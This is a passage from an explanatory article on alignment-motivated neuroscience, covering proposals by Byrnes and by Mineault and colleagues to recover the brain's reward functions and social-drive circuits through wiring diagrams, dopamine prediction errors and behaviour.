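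How the circuits for social drives are arranged would affect what a designer could change. Byrnes suspects that different groups of hypothalamic cells handle friends and enemies, which would make it easier to leave out spite. But he thinks sympathy and approval share a circuit. If so, a designer could not copy one without the other, and could only adjust how strongly each kind of situation activates the circuit.

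Mineault and colleagues suggest three ways to recover the brain's reward functions. One is to combine wiring diagrams with recordings and large genetic studies, starting with flies and mice. For example, researchers could look for connections from the cortex to dopamine areas, which might carry rewards that depend on learning. When Mineault and colleagues published their agenda in 2024, researchers had a wiring diagram of an entire fly brain but not of an entire mammal brain.

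Another method works backwards from dopamine. The prediction-error equation can be rearranged as

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

In the earlier example of a monkey learning to expect juice, the error at the juice on the second trial was 5 and the light's value was also 5. Nothing follows the juice, so the reward must have been 5 − 0 + 5 = 10. In a real brain, though, researchers would have to measure the learned values separately and exclude dopamine signals that do not represent this kind of error, such as the responses to neutral cues in rats.

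The third method infers rewards from behaviour, but different rewards can produce the same actions. Someone who leaves a generous tip may enjoy the waiter's pleasure or want to be well thought of, and a designer who has to balance sympathy against approval needs to distinguish these motives. Comparing artificial networks with brain recordings has not identified the brain's training goals either. Networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well.

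Byrnes thinks a complete human wiring diagram, and an enormous amount of work to interpret it, might also provide the missing account of human emotions. He expects that approach to take a long time, so he plans to study personality differences instead, to learn which strengths of the common human drives tend to make someone honest or considerate. A map of one brain could not show this, because a habitual liar presumably has the same circuits as everyone else.
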